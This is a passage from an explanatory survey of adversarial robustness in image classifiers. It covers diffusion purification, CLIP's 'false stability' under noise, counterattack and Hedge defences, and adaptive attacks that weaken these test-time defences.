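At 100 steps, a random change of length 1.08 would shrink to about 0.25. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann measured a similar average distance, 0.27, from natural images to the nearest decision boundary on a different network. An attacker can also choose directions that shrink less than random ones. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that these directions lie along the surface of natural images, because purification largely preserves changes along that surface and mainly removes changes that lead off it.

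### Purification in 2026

Researchers continue to propose new purifiers, such as *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reran two recent methods on 256 ImageNet images with their original classifiers. Divide-and-Conquer scored 69.5%, below its published 74.5%, and SSNI scored 72.3%, above its published 70.3%. Such a rerun tests whether a published score can be reproduced, but not whether a stronger attack would lower it.

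Purification also remains slow, because each image must pass through the diffusion model, often many times. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the models that do well on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, rely on adversarial training instead. That study uses diffusion models only during training, to generate additional images and to guide the features that the classifier learns, so they don't slow down classification.

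## CLIP and adversarial images that resist small noise

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, classifies images without a final layer trained for particular classes. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the networks on 400 million images with captions so that the embeddings of an image and its caption would point in similar directions. To sort pictures into cats, dogs and deer, a user writes a label such as "a photo of a cat" for each class. CLIP then picks the label whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's.

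CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, divides it by a temperature, usually 0.01, and applies the softmax function. Similarities of 0.28 for cat and 0.25 for dog make cat about 20 (e³) times as probable as dog. An attacker changes the pixels to move the image's embedding towards a wrong label, and a small movement can be enough to change the classification.

### How far a little noise moves the embedding

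Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far random noise moves an image's embedding relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f(x) is the embedding and n is uniform noise. A τ of 0.2 means that the embedding moves by a fifth of its length. They averaged τ over 100 random images from each of 16 datasets, with and without a PGD attack of up to 1/255.

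Weak noise of 1/255 and 4/255 moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". As the noise grew stronger, the movement rose steadily for clean images but disproportionately for attacked ones.

This noise is small relative to the photograph but larger than the attack's perturbation. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, uniform noise of 4/255 has an L2 length of about 3.5, while a perturbation of up to 1/255 has a length of at most 1.5. Yet adding the noise raised accuracy on attacked images only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

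Xing and colleagues base their explanation on a linear approximation. Weak noise n moves the embedding by about Jn, where J is the matrix of derivatives of each embedding value with respect to each pixel value. They argue that PGD leaves an image sensitive mainly along the path on which the loss rose fastest, and that random noise moves the image very little along this path.

The argument is incomplete, because random noise has only a tiny component along any one direction at a clean image too. The average of ‖Jn‖² is the noise variance times the sum of the squared entries of J. False stability under weak noise therefore means that this sum is smaller at the attacked image than at the clean one, and following a steep path to the attacked image doesn't by itself make the sum smaller there.

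### Why an earlier study found attacked images fragile

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* that small random noise can restore the correct classification of adversarial images. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 8/255 and then added uniform noise of the same size. The table shows accuracy for a network adversarially trained with TRADES and for an ordinary network. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, and Square is an attack that doesn't use gradients.

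| Attack | TRADES, no noise | TRADES, noise | Ordinary, no noise | Ordinary, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 84.7% | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| PGD | 55.8% | 56.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 54.5% | 58.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepFool | 58.2% | 65.5% | 0.8% | 74.6% |
| FAB | 53.6% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| Square | 59.5% | 67.8% | 0.4% | 56.4% |

The two studies agree on PGD, the attack used for the τ measurements. Noise returned none of the PGD images to their true class on the ordinary network, even though it lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.5 percentage points. The fragile images came mostly from attacks that end near the decision boundary, including Square, which tends to stop as soon as it succeeds.

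The number of attack steps alone doesn't explain the difference. PGD ran for 10 steps in the main CLIP tests and 20 in the CIFAR-10 tests, and in both cases it could continue past the boundary.

Different measures of stability can also give opposite results for the same images. Suppose noise moves a clean image's embedding by 0.2 and an attacked image's by 0.1, but the boundary is 0.5 from the clean embedding and only 0.05 from the attacked one. The attacked image is more stable by Xing and colleagues' measure, but it is the only one whose predicted class is likely to change. Wu and colleagues also compared how steeply the losses for the true and false classes change around an attacked image. That compares two classes for the same image, so it doesn't show whether attacked images are more stable than clean ones.

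Most of the CIFAR-10 networks had undergone adversarial training, which seems to remove false stability instead of reversing it. *Beyond False Stability* repeated the embedding measurement on two adversarially trained CLIP models and found that, as noise increased, the embeddings of clean and attacked images moved by similar amounts. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network also shows the largest differences between attacks. The type of attack and the quantity measured therefore explain the apparent conflict better than adversarial training.

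### Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues turned the fragility of attacked images into a method called Hedge Defense. It starts at a random point within 8/255 of the input and takes 20 PGD steps that raise the sum of the losses for all K classes,

Σₖ −log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Their reasoning is that adversarial training flattens the loss for the true class but leaves the false class's loss steep. Attacking every class at once should therefore weaken the false class most. On the TRADES network, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under PGD from 55.8% to 59.0%, and under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 54.5% to 70.0%. On the ordinary network, it did about as well as random noise.

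The reasoning fails for a softmax classifier with only two classes. The summed loss is lowest when both classes have a probability of 50% and rises as either becomes more likely, so raising it favors the class that is already ahead. Only the random start or a step that overshoots the boundary could correct the prediction. With more classes, the steps can change the ranking of the classes.

### Moving an image away from its own embedding

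The defence of Xing and colleagues uses neither a true label nor the predicted one. It assumes that an attacked image is stuck in a bad neighbourhood and pushes it out:

1. Add uniform noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. If τ is below 0.2, take two PGD steps from the noisy image that increase the distance between its embedding and the input's embedding. Keep the total change within 4/255 per pixel value.
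4. Average the initial noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%. Add the result to the input and classify it.

The counterattack's objective does not target a particular class, so it restores the true class only if the directions in which the embedding moves most easily lead back towards that class.

The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images attacked with 10 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. Xing and colleagues adapted Hedge Defense to CLIP for the comparison.

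| Defence | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| Random noise, 4/255 | 61.6% | 3.9% | 59.3% | 1.8% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6% | 13.8% | 54.5% | 6.6% |
| Counterattack | 59.8% | 39.2% | 49.4% | 38.4% |

For attacks of up to 4/255, they increased the counterattack to five steps. Accuracy under attack averaged 20.6% over the 16 datasets and was 12.7% on ImageNet. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell to 34.0%.

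The ImageNet losses show that many clean images trigger the counterattack. On CIFAR-10, however, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased accuracy on attacked images from 28.8% to 52.4%, so many of them had moved too far under noise to trigger the counterattack at the lower threshold. But across all 16 datasets, the higher threshold lowered average clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%. No single threshold separates clean from attacked images well on every dataset.

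The counterattack also helped CLIP models that had already been adversarially trained. It raised average accuracy under attack by 2 to 3 points for two training methods and by 14 points for a third. Xing and colleagues still used the original CLIP to compute τ, because the adversarially trained encoders hardly responded to noise.

### Longer attacks

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested the counterattack against 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy averaged 6.8% over ten datasets and was 4.7% on ImageNet. On the nine datasets that both studies used, the average was also 6.8%, compared with 16.7% in the original test with 10 attack steps. The longer attack may not explain the whole difference, because Kim and Um used the default settings, and their clean ImageNet accuracy of 51.8% suggests that their counterattack took two steps instead of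 five.

The choice of CLIP model may matter even more. On eight datasets that Kim and Um also used, *Beyond False Stability* reports 69.7% for the counterattack under 100 steps of PGD at the same budget, while Kim and Um's average for these eight is 7.5%. *Beyond False Stability* used a larger network trained on different data and a five-step counterattack, so it is unclear which difference made the counterattack so much more effective.

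Kim and Um measure how far an embedding moves under random rotations, shifts, blur, colour changes and noise, because they argue that its movement under weak noise doesn't show how badly an attack has damaged it. Movement under the random transformations grew, on average, with the attack budget. Their method counterattacks both the input and a transformed copy, with more force the further each embedding moves, and averages the two predictions. It reached 45.2% accuracy under the longer attack and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 58.7%.

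### Stronger noise reverses the test

*Beyond False Stability* keeps the counterattack but changes the test for when to use it. The new test adds uniform noise of 24/255, six times the original strength, and triggers the counterattack when the embedding moves a lot rather than a little.

| Trigger for the counterattack | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, every image counterattacked | 21.3% | 70.9% |
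| Small movement under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Large movement under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Without any defence, this CLIP model had 76.1% accuracy on clean images and almost none under attack. The new test left about 90% of clean images unchanged, which explains the gain in clean accuracy.

Without a counterattack, adding strong uniform noise (48/255) once to every image still raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%, about four fifths of the original clean accuracy. Flat boundaries would not allow this much recovery, which means many of the attacked images must have been in narrow or curved regions. The noise also lowered clean accuracy to about 65%.

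The best noise level depends on the attack. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found that movement under weak noise or strong noise alone didn't reliably separate clean images from attacks of different strengths. They use the relative increase from one to the other,

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low,

where d_low and d_high are the embedding's movements under weak and strong noise. Suppose a clean image's embedding moves by 0.2 and then 0.5, and an attacked one's by 0.15 and then 0.9. The values of r are 1.5 and 5.

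The method sets the size of the corrective noise to 0.03 + 0.042r, which gives 0.09 for the clean image and 0.24 for the attacked one. It adds this noise to several copies of the input, averages their embeddings, and moves the input's embedding towards the average and beyond it. It makes this correction only if r, plus a measure of how much slight spatial changes alter the predicted probabilities, passes a threshold. Over 12 datasets, accuracy stayed at about 60% for 10-step PGD attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

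Other recent defences also use counterattacks. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adapts the counterattack noise to each image. Under 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, it raised average accuracy by 52.4 points over undefended CLIP, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.1 points. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) shows that comparisons between such defences depend heavily on the dataset. In its tests, the original counterattack was more accurate than Hedge Defense on attacked ImageNet images (35.8% to 10.1%), but less accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 images (18.4% to 40.5%).

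### When the attack reveals the true class

High accuracy on attacked images doesn't necessarily mean that a defence has recovered what the picture shows. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) flips an image and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, then records how each change shifts the embedding. If the five shifts point in nearly the same direction, it corrects the embedding by seven times their average. Over 13 datasets, it classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly but only 60.2% of clean ones.

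The oddity is clearest on Country211, a dataset that tests whether a model can identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. Undefended CLIP identified the country in 15.3% of clean photographs, but with the correction it did so in 65.6% of attacked ones. Su and Balogh explain that untargeted PGD uses the true label to set the direction in which it pushes the embedding. Reversing that push can reveal the label even if CLIP could not have recognised it from the original photograph.

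They tested this explanation on six datasets by changing how much the attack used the true label. The corrected accuracy was:

- 81.4% for ordinary untargeted PGD
- 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as the class changed
- 37.5% when the attack pushed the embedding away from its original position without using a label
- 35.4% when the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class

On some ordinary classifiers, noise returned images from targeted attacks to their true class especially often. On CLIP, these images were the hardest to correct, because the method benefits from the direction an untargeted attack gets from the true label.

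### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these results assume that the attacker knows CLIP but not the defence added to it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that this assumption can be misleading. They tested nine defences that adjust the input or the network for each image, including Hedge Defense. None was significantly better than the best ordinary robust networks, and four made the underlying network less robust. The defences also made classification take between 2 and 518 times as long.

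For Hedge Defense, they built attacks against a five-step version, averaging over four random starts, and tested the images on the full 20-step version. Accuracy was 61.0%, below both the reported 65.7% and the 63.0% for the same network without the defence. Using only images made against the undefended network would have given 65.9%, making the defence look like an improvement.

Part of Hedge Defense's original gain arose because AutoAttack returns the unmodified image when it fails to fool the network. A robust network resists many attacks, so many of the "attacked" images sent to Hedge Defense were clean. Croce and colleagues recommend also sending the defence the failed perturbations, because a defence can itself push an image that is near the decision boundary into the wrong class.

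Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on their defence but give no results for it. The attacker approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step and runs PGD on the classification loss after that step. Su and Balogh tested two other adaptive attacks with a budget of 4/255 on six datasets. One made the counterattack move the embedding as little as possible, and average accuracy fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. The other raised both the classification loss and the embedding's movement, and left average accuracy at 2.8%.

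Their own defence lost most of its accuracy too. An attack that triggered the correction and made it fail reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2%, and an attack that tried to avoid triggering the correction reduced it to 24.3%. Kim and Um's method fell from 45.2% to 17.5% on their ten datasets when the attack accounted for the whole procedure.

The newer tests based on strong noise may also be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade them. *Beyond False Stability* and Malik and colleagues generate their attacks against CLIP alone, without trying to evade the test. An attacker who knows the test could add the embedding's average movement under noise to the attack's objective, as earlier attackers did with density scores and log-odds.
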